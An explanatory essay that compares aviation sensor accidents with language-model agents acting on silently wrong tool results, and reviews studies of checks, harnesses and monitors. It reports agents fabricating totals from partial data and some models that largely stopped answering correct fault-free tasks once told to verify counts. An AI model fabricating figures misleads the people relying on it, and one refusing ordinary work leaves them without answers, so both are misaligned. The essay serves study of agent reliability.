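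As the aircraft began to follow the glide path to the runway, the autothrottle entered a mode meant for the last moments of a landing, which normally starts below 27 feet, and reduced the engines to minimum thrust. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was accurate, and kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path. This slowed the aircraft further and brought it closer to a stall, in which the wings no longer provide enough lift.

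The pilots could see several signs of trouble. The captain's display showed −8 feet while the first officer's showed the correct height, and both displays showed "RETARD", the name of the autothrottle's mode. At 750 feet, the speed dropped below the selected 144 knots. The crew were still doing the landing checklist and did not react until the stall warning at 460 feet. The first officer then pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over, and the autothrottle, still on, pulled them back. By the time the throttles were fully forward, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled about 350 feet above the ground. The crash killed nine people and injured 120.

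The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the pilots could not have known that the autothrottle was using the wrong height. Their in-flight manuals had no procedure for an altimeter error. Boeing argued that such a checklist has to start from a failure that an alert or warning identifies, and this failure triggered none. Since 2004, a Boeing pre-departure guide had advised against using the autothrottle for landing with a broken radio altimeter, but that advice helps only if someone knows the altimeter is broken.

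### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air, and a wing stalls if the angle is too high. The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side. Boeing added a function called MCAS to this model, which tilted the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down when the angle was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. On each flight, MCAS read only one of the sensors.

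On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX after repeated problems with the plane's speed and altitude displays. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the new sensor read 21° too high and the installation test missed the error. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then cut the power to the tail's electric motor and flew on to Jakarta. The captain's log entry mentioned speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but left out the stall warning, which had been active throughout the flight, and the crew's use of the cutoff switches.

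The same aircraft took off the next morning as Lion Air 610. When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. They extended the flaps, which stopped it, and retracted them again about three minutes later. The flight recorder then logged 17 activations in just over four minutes. The pilots countered them with the electric trim switches, but each use reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later because the sensor still read too high. The first officer's later corrections were too small, and the force needed to hold the nose up reached 103 pounds. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

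Comparing the two sensors' readings would have exposed the fault. Boeing had designed an alert for when they differed by at least 10° for ten seconds, but a software mistake restricted it to aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air, like about 80 percent of airlines, had not bought. KNKT found that the previous crew would probably have reported the alert if it had appeared, and that the repair procedure for it would have led the engineers to check the sensor's angle.

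Boeing's safety analysis had also underestimated the danger. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as "major", which was too low to require a systematic analysis of how single failures could cause it. Its pilots tried a false movement of 0.6° in a simulator, but not the 2.5° that MCAS could command at low speed. Its engineers and test pilots judged repeated activations no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each movement. The crew had no training on MCAS, and the flight manual didn't mention it.

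On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed after a similar fault, killing all 157 people on board, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* recounts that MCAS pushed the nose down four times in response to the left sensor, while the engines remained at takeoff thrust. The investigators' accounts all start from a false sensor reading. The Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical problems for the false readings, while the NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. France's BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian account of MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance.

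Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

### Qantas 72

The Airbus A330 that flew from Singapore towards Perth on 7 October 2008 had much better protection. Three separate units supplied angle-of-attack values to its flight-control computers, which compared them 25 times a second. Even so, false data from one unit made the aircraft dive twice.

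ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how the computers filtered the data:

1. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast this input could change.
2. If either sensor strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers ignored the current values for 1.2 seconds and used the last good one.
3. If a sensor stayed wrong for more than a second, they excluded its unit for the rest of the flight.
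4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took one new average without limiting the change or checking it against the median.

Unit 1 was sending brief false values marked as valid. One spike started the 1.2-second wait, and another was present when the wait ended. According to Airbus's simulations, the computers then averaged 50.6° from sensor 1 with 2.3° from sensor 2 and used the result, 26°. They responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces that control pitch, 10° nose-down. The captain's control stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The dive threw most people not wearing seat belts to the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured.

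The false values probably arose when the unit combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. This resembles a tool whose `amount` field holds the order price instead of the refund. The ATSB could not determine what triggered this error. The A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours without another known dive of this kind. Airbus has redesigned the filter.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

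On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A lamp on the control panel went out when the electric power that opened the valve was switched off. The unlit lamp meant only that the valve had been commanded to close, but the operators thought it had closed. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reported that the valve let cooling water escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes. About half of the reactor core melted.

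The operators had other evidence. The pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, but they attributed the heat to a small leak they already knew about. Another gauge suggested that the system held too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling.

A payment tool that returns "success" as soon as it has sent an instruction has the same defect as the lamp, which showed only that a signal had been sent to the valve. The remedy is to check the result directly, with a position sensor on the valve or by looking at the customer's account.

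### What each defence misses

A range check rejects impossible values. The Airbus computers switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections if their angle-of-attack input fell outside −10° to +30°. They checked the averaged input, which was 26°, so the false 50.6° reading did not trigger the switch. Even a check on each sensor would miss wrong values that are physically possible. At one point on Lion Air 610, the left sensor read 18° and the right one −3°, and an aircraft can fly at either angle.

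A rate limit restricts how fast an input can change. With a limit of 1° per second, a 50° spike that lasted 0.4 seconds would shift the input by only 0.4°. But a sensor that stayed 21° too high would shift it by the full 21° within 21 seconds. The Lion Air sensor was already wrong at takeoff, so there was no sudden change for a rate limit to slow.

Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but usually can't show which one is right, so the redesigned MCAS does nothing when they disagree. With three sensors, a system can vote, for example by using the median (the middle value). In the table, the true angle is 2.3° in every row. The first row uses the two Qantas readings and assumes sensor 3 was correct, while the other rows are invented.

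| What is wrong | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Average of 1 and 2 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 has a false spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 26° | 2.3° |
| Sensors 2 and 3 are wrong alike | 2.3° | 4.3° | 4.3° | 3.3° | 4.3° |
| All three are wrong alike | 12° | 12° | 12° | 12° | 12° |

The median would have prevented the Qantas dives, but Airbus didn't use it because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the aircraft. Sideways movement through the air could affect both in the same way, and the median would then come from one of them even if sensor 1 was correct. Averaging one sensor from each side halves such an error. For the case in the last row, no method of combining the values can help.

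A control system can also predict the next reading from physics and reject readings that differ too much from the prediction. One common rule rejects a reading z if

|z − ẑ| > kσ,

where ẑ is the prediction, σ is the normal size of the prediction error and k is often about 3. Suppose an aircraft is at 2,000 feet and descending at 12 feet per second. Its predicted height one second later is 1,988 feet. If σ is 15 feet and k is 3, the system rejects any reading more than 45 feet from the prediction, and −8 feet would fail by a wide margin.

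The rule can miss a slow drift. If each accepted reading becomes the starting point for the next prediction, an altimeter that drifts by 5 feet per second passes every check and is 300 feet wrong after a minute. The rule can also reject a correct reading, for example when the aircraft crosses a cliff and its height above the ground jumps. The prediction can be wrong too, as it was when the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators relied on thruster data in the wrong unit.

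The last defence is to switch to a simpler mode or hand control to a person. During the second Qantas dive, the computers detected inconsistencies in their own calculations and switched to a mode with fewer protections, which reduced the nose-down movement. This defence works only after something has detected a problem, and nothing did on Turkish Airlines 1951. A mode that is safe in one situation can also be dangerous in another. Minimum thrust, for example, is safe just before touchdown but dangerous at 700 feet. A person also needs time to take over. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within three seconds, but the pilots on the flight before the accident needed more than three minutes to recognise the problem.

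### Errors that every sensor shares

Redundancy works best when sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a wrong value on a given flight. The chance that at least two are wrong is then about

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million.

If a shared cause, such as a calibration mistake that affects all three sensors, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring, it accounts for more than three-quarters of the total risk. With five sensors, the chance that a majority fail independently falls to about 1 in 100 million, but the risk from the shared cause stays at 1 in 100,000.

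Redundant checks can miss an error in the design itself. Each Airbus flight-control computer had two channels that checked each other, with software written by different teams. But both teams worked from the same specification, and the gap in the filter was part of the design. After the first Qantas dive, a second computer took over and later commanded the second dive. Airbus had foreseen that two sensors with matching errors could outvote the correct one, but had judged this extremely improbable. The Qantas accident exposed a different weakness, since it needed only one faulty unit.

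### Automation bias in people

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) reviews experiments and accidents, and distinguishes misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it). In the experiments, people often missed failures of an automated monitor when they had other tasks to do, especially if it had been consistently reliable. They were much better at noticing the failures when monitoring was their only task. Frequent false alarms instead led people to ignore or switch off warning systems.

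In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots missed about half of the cases in which the automation silently failed to carry out an instruction, such as a change of altitude. They also shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning that no other instrument supported, and many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there.

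Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis of their own reports, so it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the difference. The study also had no flights without automation for comparison.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

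Engineers know which angles of attack are possible and how quickly they can change. Most tool results, such as a shop's monthly refund total, have much looser limits. Other results, such as a temperature or a percentage, are closer to sensor readings.

The Airbus computers received new values every 40 milliseconds, so they could compare each one with the last. An agent usually receives one refund list. It could compare the total with February's, but refunds can double in a month for ordinary reasons.

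Aircraft designers install spare sensors in advance, but an agent may have only one tool, and calling it twice is like reading the same sensor twice. An agent with a second source may be better off than a computer with two identical sensors, because it may have a reason to trust one source over the other when they disagree. For example, a bank's record is better evidence of what a shop paid in refunds than the shop's refund list.

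The Qantas captain had about two seconds to react. An agent reporting a refund total can usually wait for another tool call, so it can run checks that no flight computer would have time for. In *RITE*, however, agents rarely went back to the source of a wrong value.

The 737's autothrottle received an altitude reading marked as valid. It did not switch to the other altimeter because the left one had registered no error. A language model can read a date, a unit or a note such as "Showing 100 of 200 results", and its context can contain two conflicting totals at once. This context is probably an agent's greatest advantage, but agents often fail to use it. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error, but agents seldom acted on it.

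Pilots have other instruments and emergency training, and some still missed the fault. The shop's owner may see only the sentence "Refunds in March came to $2,500." Overreliance can then occur twice, when the agent accepts the list and when the owner accepts the agent's answer. The agent's mistake resembles automation bias, and the models that made up justifications for a broken calculator's output resemble the pilots who remembered signs that weren't there. But the causes may differ, so a remedy that works for pilots may not work for a language model.

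## Ways to check a result, and when a check is worth its cost

A flight computer can compare a sensor's reading with physical limits, with the previous reading or with another sensor. An agent has similar options for a tool result:

- A sanity check compares the result with itself and with common knowledge. A refund list that contains the same refund twice fails it, and so does a total of minus $2,500.
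- A re-query asks the same tool the same question again and compares the two replies.
- Corroboration compares the result with a source that does not depend on the tool, such as the bank's record of the shop's payments.

An agent that changes something can also read the record back. If the payment tool returns "success" for the 40 outstanding refunds, the agent can call `list_refunds` to see whether they are still unpaid. The agent has to read the record that the change should have altered. A cached copy might still show the refunds as unpaid after they went through, and a log of payment instructions might include payments that never went through.

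### What each kind of check catches

| Fault in the refund list | Sanity check | Re-query | Corroboration with the bank's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation: 100 of 200 refunds | Only if the reply includes the full count | No, the same 100 come back | Yes |
| Staleness: a copy from 28 March | Only if the reply includes a date | Only once the cache has a new copy | Yes |
| Ignored filter: 240 refunds, not 200 | Yes, if each record shows its payment status | No | Yes |
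| Unit error: cents read as dollars | Probably, because $500,000 is implausible | No | Yes |
| Passing corruption: one reply gives each refund as $20 | Unlikely, because $20 is plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting corruption: every reply gives $20 | Unlikely, for the same reason | No | Yes |

Sanity checks take the least effort, because the agent often already has everything it needs, but they catch only errors that look wrong. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. The last digit must be 7, so a quick check rejects a calculator's answer of 138 but not 137.

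Repeating a query catches only temporary faults. If the two replies differ, the difference shows that one is wrong or that the data changed in between, but not which reply to use. Repeating a call is also safe only for read-only tools. In the SilentGuard experiments, a harness that sent every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average.

Corroboration catches the most faults, but an agent often has no second source, and two correct sources can disagree. If the shop sent five of its refunds on 31 March and the bank dated them 1 April, the bank's March total would be $4,875. The agent would then have to work out that the $125 difference comes from the dates.

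### A relation between three counts

An agent without a second source can still ask the same tool related questions and see whether the answers fit together. SilentGuard's main check uses an invariant, meaning a relation that must hold between correct results. Every refund dated March either has the status "paid" or doesn't, and none can do both. The two groups therefore add up to all the March refunds:

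N(March and paid) + N(March and not paid) = N(March),

where N is the count that the tool returns. With a working filter, this gives 200 + 40 = 240. If the server ignores the status, it returns 240 for all three queries, and 240 + 240 is not 240. The harness then knows that the tool has not answered properly, although it doesn't know the true count.

The check has to cover every condition in the request. Suppose an agent requests the number of paid refunds in March, and the server applies the status but ignores the month. If the database holds 2,400 paid and 480 unpaid refunds from all months, the tool returns 2,400. Checking the status finds nothing wrong, because the tool's paid and unpaid counts for March add up to its March total of 2,880. Checking the month exposes the fault, because the tool also returns 2,400 paid refunds outside March and 2,400 for all months, when the count for all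 months should be the sum of the other two.

Each condition takes two extra queries, so the shop's request needs four. SilentGuard tested the check by running the harness without a model on 36 counting tasks, using fault types the check was designed to catch. Testing every condition caught 97.2 percent of the faulty results and took 5.2 extra queries on average. Testing the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure caught just as many with 2.3. A correct result still takes 5.2 on average, because the harness can't stop until every condition has passed.

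The harness can test a single filter by changing its value and checking whether the count changes. If the shop's tool returns 240 for both "paid" and "unpaid", it has probably ignored the status, although a month with equal numbers of each would give the same result. In the probes of public APIs, this test caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names. For a list, the harness can test whether each record meets the filter, whether any record repeats, and whether the length matches the stated total. These tests would catch the 40 unpaid refunds in a list of 240. They would not detect the missing records in the list of 100 if it came without a total, because the first two tests examine only the records the tool returned.

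In the documentation of 13 public APIs, the researchers found that 61 of 84 operations allow at least one such test. These include all 43 operations that search or list records, but only 5 of the 16 that look up a single item. An agent that asks for one customer's balance therefore usually has no such test to run.

### Where the count identity fails

The identity can raise a false alarm when the tool works. Suppose 5 of the 240 March refunds have no status, and the database leaves blank entries out of both "paid" and "not paid". The counts are then 200 and 35, which add up to 235 instead of 240. Counting the blank entries as a third group solves this, but SilentGuard doesn't do it. The identity also fails if a refund arrives between two of the queries or if the service only estimates its totals. It held on all 25 live queries tried, which is a small sample.

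The check can also reject a correct answer when the server has a fault that does not affect that answer. A server that handles "paid" correctly but ignores "not" would return 200 for both queries. The sum would be 400, and the harness would withhold the correct count of 200.

The more serious limit is that the identity can hold even when the server puts records in the wrong group. Suppose 10 of the 40 unpaid refunds have the status "paid in part", and the server counts every status that begins with "paid" as paid. It returns 210 paid and 30 unpaid, which add up to 240, so the wrong count passes.

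To look for such gaps, the researchers wrote six more fault types after they had fixed the design, and ran each on the 36 tasks:

| Fault in the server | Wrong counts with no check | Tasks in which the check failed the result | Wrong counts that still got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also matches words with the same stem | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Counts some records twice through their tags | 36 | 15 | 21 |
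| Leaves empty fields out of "not" queries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omits part of the database | 20 | 36 | 0 |
| Skips tied records between pages | 9 | 36 | 0 |
| Uses an index with missing entries | 35 | 35 | 0 |

The first two faults never triggered the check, and all 53 wrong counts that got through came from them. The third never triggered it either, but did no harm in these tasks. For the fourth and fifth, the harness withheld every count, including 43 correct ones.

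The check also can't show whether the agent asked the right question. The researchers replayed the final queries behind 60 wrong answers from their tests on real APIs, and the identity would have caught 8. In 14, the agent had dropped a condition and left only one term in its query. In the other 38, the identity held because the agent had written a wrong but self-consistent query, such as one with plain words where a named field belonged.

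### Checking an answer against the data that arrived

Another common approach is to check the agent's answer against the tool results. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that does this mostly with ordinary code. It rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool result. If the answer contains no value, the monitor prompts the agent to restate the result. For sums, averages and counts, it repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved and compares its figure with the agent's. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the question.

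This catches invented numbers and bad arithmetic. It cannot catch the shop's $2,500, because the code would add up the same 100 refunds and get the same total. It also cannot catch the $32,000 revenue figure in their own tests. On partial data, the code-only version of the monitor did not reduce fabrication.

The method tests whether the answer follows from the data, but when a list is truncated, the data themselves are incomplete. The monitor also started only after an error had appeared in the run, and a truncated reply contains no error.

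### Should an agent check every result?

The case for checking everything has three premises:

1. Any tool result may be silently wrong.
2. A check can catch some of the wrong results.
3. A wrong result that nobody catches does more harm than a check costs.

The first two are hard to dispute. The third is often true, but it compares the harm from one wrong result with the effort of one check. The agent would have to check all its results, and most of them are correct.

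Suppose 2 percent of results are silently wrong, a check catches 80 percent of those, and each one that gets through does $500 of harm. A check costs $0.10. It also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of correct results, and each false alarm costs $20 of somebody's time. Out of 1,000 results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct results | 49 | 931 | 980 |
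| All results | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Checking 1,000 results prevents 16 × $500 = $8,000 of harm. The checks cost 1,000 × $0.10 = $100 and the false alarms cost 49 × $20 = $980, so on average each check prevents $8 of harm and costs $1.08. If real alarms also cost $20 each to handle, the average cost rises to $1.40. The check is worthwhile even though only 16 of the 65 alarms, about one in four, are real.

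Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how often results are wrong and how much harm a wrong result does. In this example, the price of the check itself hardly matters, because false alarms account for nine-tenths of the spending. At a 2 percent fault rate, the check pays only if a wrong result does more than $67.50 of harm ($1.08 ÷ 0.016). At $500 of harm, it pays only if more than about 0.27 percent of results are wrong. Many results fall below one of these limits, such as a lookup that the agent makes only to choose its next search. Checks also take time and use more text. With SilentGuard, a faulty run in the main test took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as much text.

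Another objection is that people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. If the shop's owner ignores half of them, the $8 falls to $4. The problem gets worse when faults are rarer. At a fault rate of 0.2 percent, the same check would raise about 32 alarms for each real one. A poor check can be nearly useless even when faults are common. In an early version of the monitor by Kaynar and colleagues, a language model simply judged whether each answer was fabricated. Its 118 rejections included 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones.

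Sources that share an error are a problem for the second premise. If the bank's record is really an export from the shop's own database, it will repeat any mistake in that database. If half the faults that the check would have caught are of this kind, detection falls from 80 to 40 percent, and the gain from $8 to $4. That is still more than the cost, but the agent is now more confident in the errors that pass, because two sources seem to agree.

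A check that withholds results also withholds some correct answers, a loss that the sum above includes in the $20 per false alarm. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) separates the two effects, treating a check's net value as the value of any extra verified successes, plus the harm avoided by stopping wrong results, minus the running cost. The first term can be negative because a check may lose correct answers. In the test with six new faults, SilentGuard stopped 79 wrong counts and lost 43 correct ones. Ignoring running costs, it was worth using there if a wrong count does more than about 0.54 times as much harm as a correct one does good (43 ÷ 79). Every server in that test had a fault, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

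The premises therefore support checking a result when the chance of a fault, the chance that the check catches it and the harm it would cause are large enough in combination, but they don't support checking every result.

### When a check cannot change the decision

A check is useful only if its outcome could change what the agent does, even if the check is free. Suppose asking the shop's owner to look into a figure costs $20 and always prevents the harm. With the numbers in the table, a result the check flagged has a 16 in 65 chance of being wrong, and a result that passed has a 4 in 935 chance.

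- If an error would do $50 of harm, the expected harm after an alarm is about $12. That is less than $20, so the agent should use the figure anyway.
- If an error would do $500 of harm, the expected harm is about $123 after an alarm and $2 after a pass. The agent should ask the owner in the first case and use the figure in the second.
- If an error would do $10,000 of harm, the expected harm after a pass is still about $43. The agent should ask the owner in any case.

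*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this in general for an agent that must decide whether to act on a stored note. Let κ be the cost of not acting, p⁻ the chance of an error after the check has failed, and p⁺ the chance of an error after it has passed. The check can be useful only if

κ/p⁻ < harm < κ/p⁺.

For the shop, the limits are about $81 and $4,700. A better check widens this range. A check that never misses an error has no upper limit if it costs less than $19.60, which is the 98 percent of $20 that it saves by avoiding unnecessary questions to the owner.

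The fault rate may also change over time, for example when a server is overloaded. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a formula for how much it is worth to know whether a tool is currently in a bad state. Suppose the shop's tool is wrong 0.1 percent of the time when it works normally and 10 percent when it is degraded, and the other numbers stay the same. The expected costs per result are:

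| | Normal | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $0.50 | $50.00 |
| Check | $1.20 | $11.00 |

If the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the tool is degraded, its best choice is to check, at an average cost of $3.16. If it knew the tool's state, it could check only when the tool is degraded, and the average would fall to $2.60, so knowing the state is worth $0.56 per result. If the normal fault rate were 2 percent, checking would be best in both states, so knowing the state would be worth nothing. The shop would have to estimate all of these rates. The paper tests its formulas almost entirely in simulation.

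### Rejecting a correct result

A suspicious agent can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 1,000 single questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that contradicted what the model had probably learned in training. The benchmark treated the tool's value as correct. The other 250 questions needed no tool. A rule-based program and two language models labelled each response by majority vote.

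The 19 models ignored the tool's value in 0.67 to 30.43 percent of the questions that needed a tool. Two older Llama models had the highest rates, and no other model exceeded 5.5 percent. The models failed to call the tool at all on 12 to 29 percent of these questions, and 18 of the 19 made this mistake more often than they ignored the tool's value.

Models ignored financial results the most. By the program's labels, the median rate of ignored results was 12.24 percent in finance and 0.68 percent in cybersecurity, excluding the two Llama models. Soni suggests that share prices and company values the models remember may compete with the tool's. These rates are probably too high, because the program can mislabel a faithful paraphrase as an ignored result. The test has only one turn per question, so it can't show whether a model that doubted a result would have checked it.

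The same behaviour would have scored well in the search tests by Yang and colleagues, where the tool gave a plausible but wrong answer and the model should have kept its own. In both tests, the model sees a believable value that contradicts its memory. A model that always followed its tools would never ignore a result in *ToolFailBench* but would adopt every error in the search tests, so a score on either test alone cannot show that a model has good judgement.

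### The agent's belief against the source

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) tests both situations together. Models were given general-knowledge questions with a set of linked facts, and only the facts varied. In the four versions, the facts were right, led to a wrong answer, lacked a necessary fact, or included both the right and wrong facts. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer scores zero.

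One study tested existing methods for combining a model's memory with a source. With the larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the source or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 when the source's facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that relied on memory first avoided that loss, but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right.

A fixed habit can't do well everywhere, and the reason is simple arithmetic. If a share π of sources is right, the average score is

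π × (score with right sources) + (1 − π) × (score with wrong sources).

A method that scores 70 when its source is right and −65 when its source is wrong averages 56.5 if 90 percent of sources are right, 2.5 if half are, and −24.5 if 30 percent are. Without any source, the model answered 43.4 percent of questions correctly and 44.6 percent wrongly, for a score of −1.2. Following the source therefore scores higher than answering from memory if more than about 47 percent of sources are right.

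When the model and the source disagree, an agent needs to know how often each is right. Suppose a tool is right 98 percent of the time and the model's memory 60 percent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the tool is right and not the memory are

(0.98 × 0.4) : (0.02 × 0.6), or about 33 to 1.

If the tool were right only half the time, the odds would be 2 to 3, and the agent should prefer its memory. When the agent has no memory of the shop's refunds, it can treat its doubts about a total only as a reason to look for another source.

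Pham Van and Tran tested AdaCAD, which gives a source more weight the more it changes the model's prediction. With the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, this weight was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer by itself but where the facts it was given were wrong, it answered wrongly 70 percent of the time with AdaCAD and 20 percent without it.

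Their own method estimates how reliable each remembered fact is, lets the user set π, and answers only if some answer is more likely than not to be right. It beat the best existing method at every mixture of right and wrong sources, by up to 26 points. But the researchers set π to the true share, which a real user would have to estimate. The gains also disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

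Consulting two outside sources isn't enough by itself either, because the agent still has to respond to any disagreement between them. *ConflictScore* (2026), which tests how models write from contradictory sources, reports that models often commit to one side even when told to point out conflicts. For GPT-5.4 Mini, detailed instructions moved the score for this fault only from 0.51 to 0.50.

Kawada and Kellis measured how twelve models weigh their own beliefs against a value supplied by a tool or a user, using more than ten million trials. On arithmetic problems, the models gave too little weight to their initial beliefs. If a model at first considers 127 ten times as likely as 137, a rational reasoner would keep that ratio and then adjust it for a calculator's reliability. The models in effect raised the ratio to a power between 0.20 and 0.65. At a power of 0.4, ten to one shrinks to about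 2.5 to one before the calculator's answer has any influence. The models discounted their beliefs more when the value came from a tool than when a user stated it.

A model also most readily accepts values that it already rates as likely, so errors that the tool and the model share do the most damage. An agent that accepts a result because it "looks right" is partly checking the tool against the model's own beliefs, which share some of the tool's errors.

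Kawada and Kellis also had models judge a proposed answer in one trial and solve the same problem with that answer supplied in another. In logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when judging. Longer deliberation reduced this rate in only one model.

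## What happened when agents were told to check, warned or blocked

The simplest way to protect the shop from a wrong refund total would be to tell the agent in its instructions to check every list before using it. The shop could also have a second program review the agent's work, or have the harness withhold any total that fails a check. Researchers have tried all three. After an instruction, the model still decides whether to trust a result, and it can usually overrule a reviewer because the reviewer only advises. If the harness withholds the total, the model can't use it.

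### Instructions to the agent

Sun and colleagues found that a short disclaimer about the calculator helped models spot its wrong outputs when they had a single output to judge. Kraishan tried something similar on agents in the middle of a task, telling Claude Haiku 4.5 and its reasoning version to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. These agents treated a silently corrupted result as a problem 60.6 percent of the time without the instruction and 59.6 percent of the time with it. The false alarm rate didn't change either, so the instruction apparently didn't make them more suspicious. He tested only one wording on one model family, and another might do better.

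*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested longer instructions on seven open-weight models, using a tool that returns only a total. The models had previously given a wrong count in 74.0 percent of faulty runs. With a checklist covering each result's form, plausibility and agreement with the request, the count was still wrong in 72.3 percent. Another prompt warned that a successful reply can contain wrong data and told agents to answer that the count could not be determined if they couldn't confirm it. With that prompt, the count was wrong in 73.3 percent. Neither prompt gave the agents anything to compare the total with, so they had no basis for telling whether 240 refunds or 200 was correct.

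In *RITE*, agents could check a tool result by calling the source again, which returned the correct value. The researchers tested an instruction called State Checker, which tells the model to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and to consider whether it needs verification before using it. Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 each reran 81 of the test's silent-error cases with this instruction. They noticed more errors and called the source again more often, GLM-5.2 more than three times as often as before. Their success rates rose much less, and Opus's didn't rise at all. Noticing errors was only part of the problem, since agents in that test also lost corrections they had already fetched.

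Kaynar and colleagues tested an honesty prompt, which told agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. Across all the faults they tested, it cut fabricated answers from 17.3 to 13.7 percent with almost no loss of correct answers. It worked best when the tool had refused access, such as after a denied permission, where fabrication fell from 15 to 6 percent. On partial data, fabrication rose from 38 to 40 percent. An instruction not to invent values doesn't cover an agent that adds up half a table, because its total comes from data the tool returned. The same applies to the shop's agent and its $2,500 figure.

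The SilentGuard researchers also told models exactly how to check a count. The models were to run the extra queries themselves and answer that the count could not be determined if the numbers did not add up. This helped the open-weight models somewhat, but 56.2 percent of their counts were still wrong. Three stronger models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong counts in only 4.5 percent of faulty runs. However, their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, probably because they mostly refused to answer.

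### Reviewers that advise

In the SilentGuard tests, a second copy of the agent's own model reviewed each tool call before it ran and could send it back for revision up to five times. With this review, 73.8 percent of counts were still wrong. The calls were usually reasonable, and the fault appeared only in the tool's reply.

The Monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues did better on a wider range of faults. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents it supervised. Once an error message appears, the Monitor reads the record after every step and can add advice to the agent's next turn, up to five times per run. When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor compares it with the tool results. Three of its checks are ordinary code, and in a fourth the model judges whether the answer addresses the question. A rejection comes with advice, and the agent may revise its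 answer once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily lose a correct answer.

For totals, the Monitor repeats the addition before it searches the tool results for the figure. If it searched first, it would reject the correct $5,000, which appears nowhere in a list of $25 refunds.

| | No Monitor | Code checks only | All four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
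| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The gains were largest for the weaker agents. Correct answers rose from 19 to 39 percent for the smaller Llama model and from 33 to 55 percent for the larger one. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

Some of the improvement probably came from help with recovery rather than better detection. The Monitor's instructions list the kinds of fault in the test and a strategy for each, such as retrying a locked database once or twice, or looking for another source after a denied permission. A stronger model with that list should help an agent recover from an explicit fault. For partial data, the listed strategy is to retry once and then treat the data as unavailable, which would be sensible for the shop's agent.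 But the Monitor acts only after an error message, and in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs it never acted.

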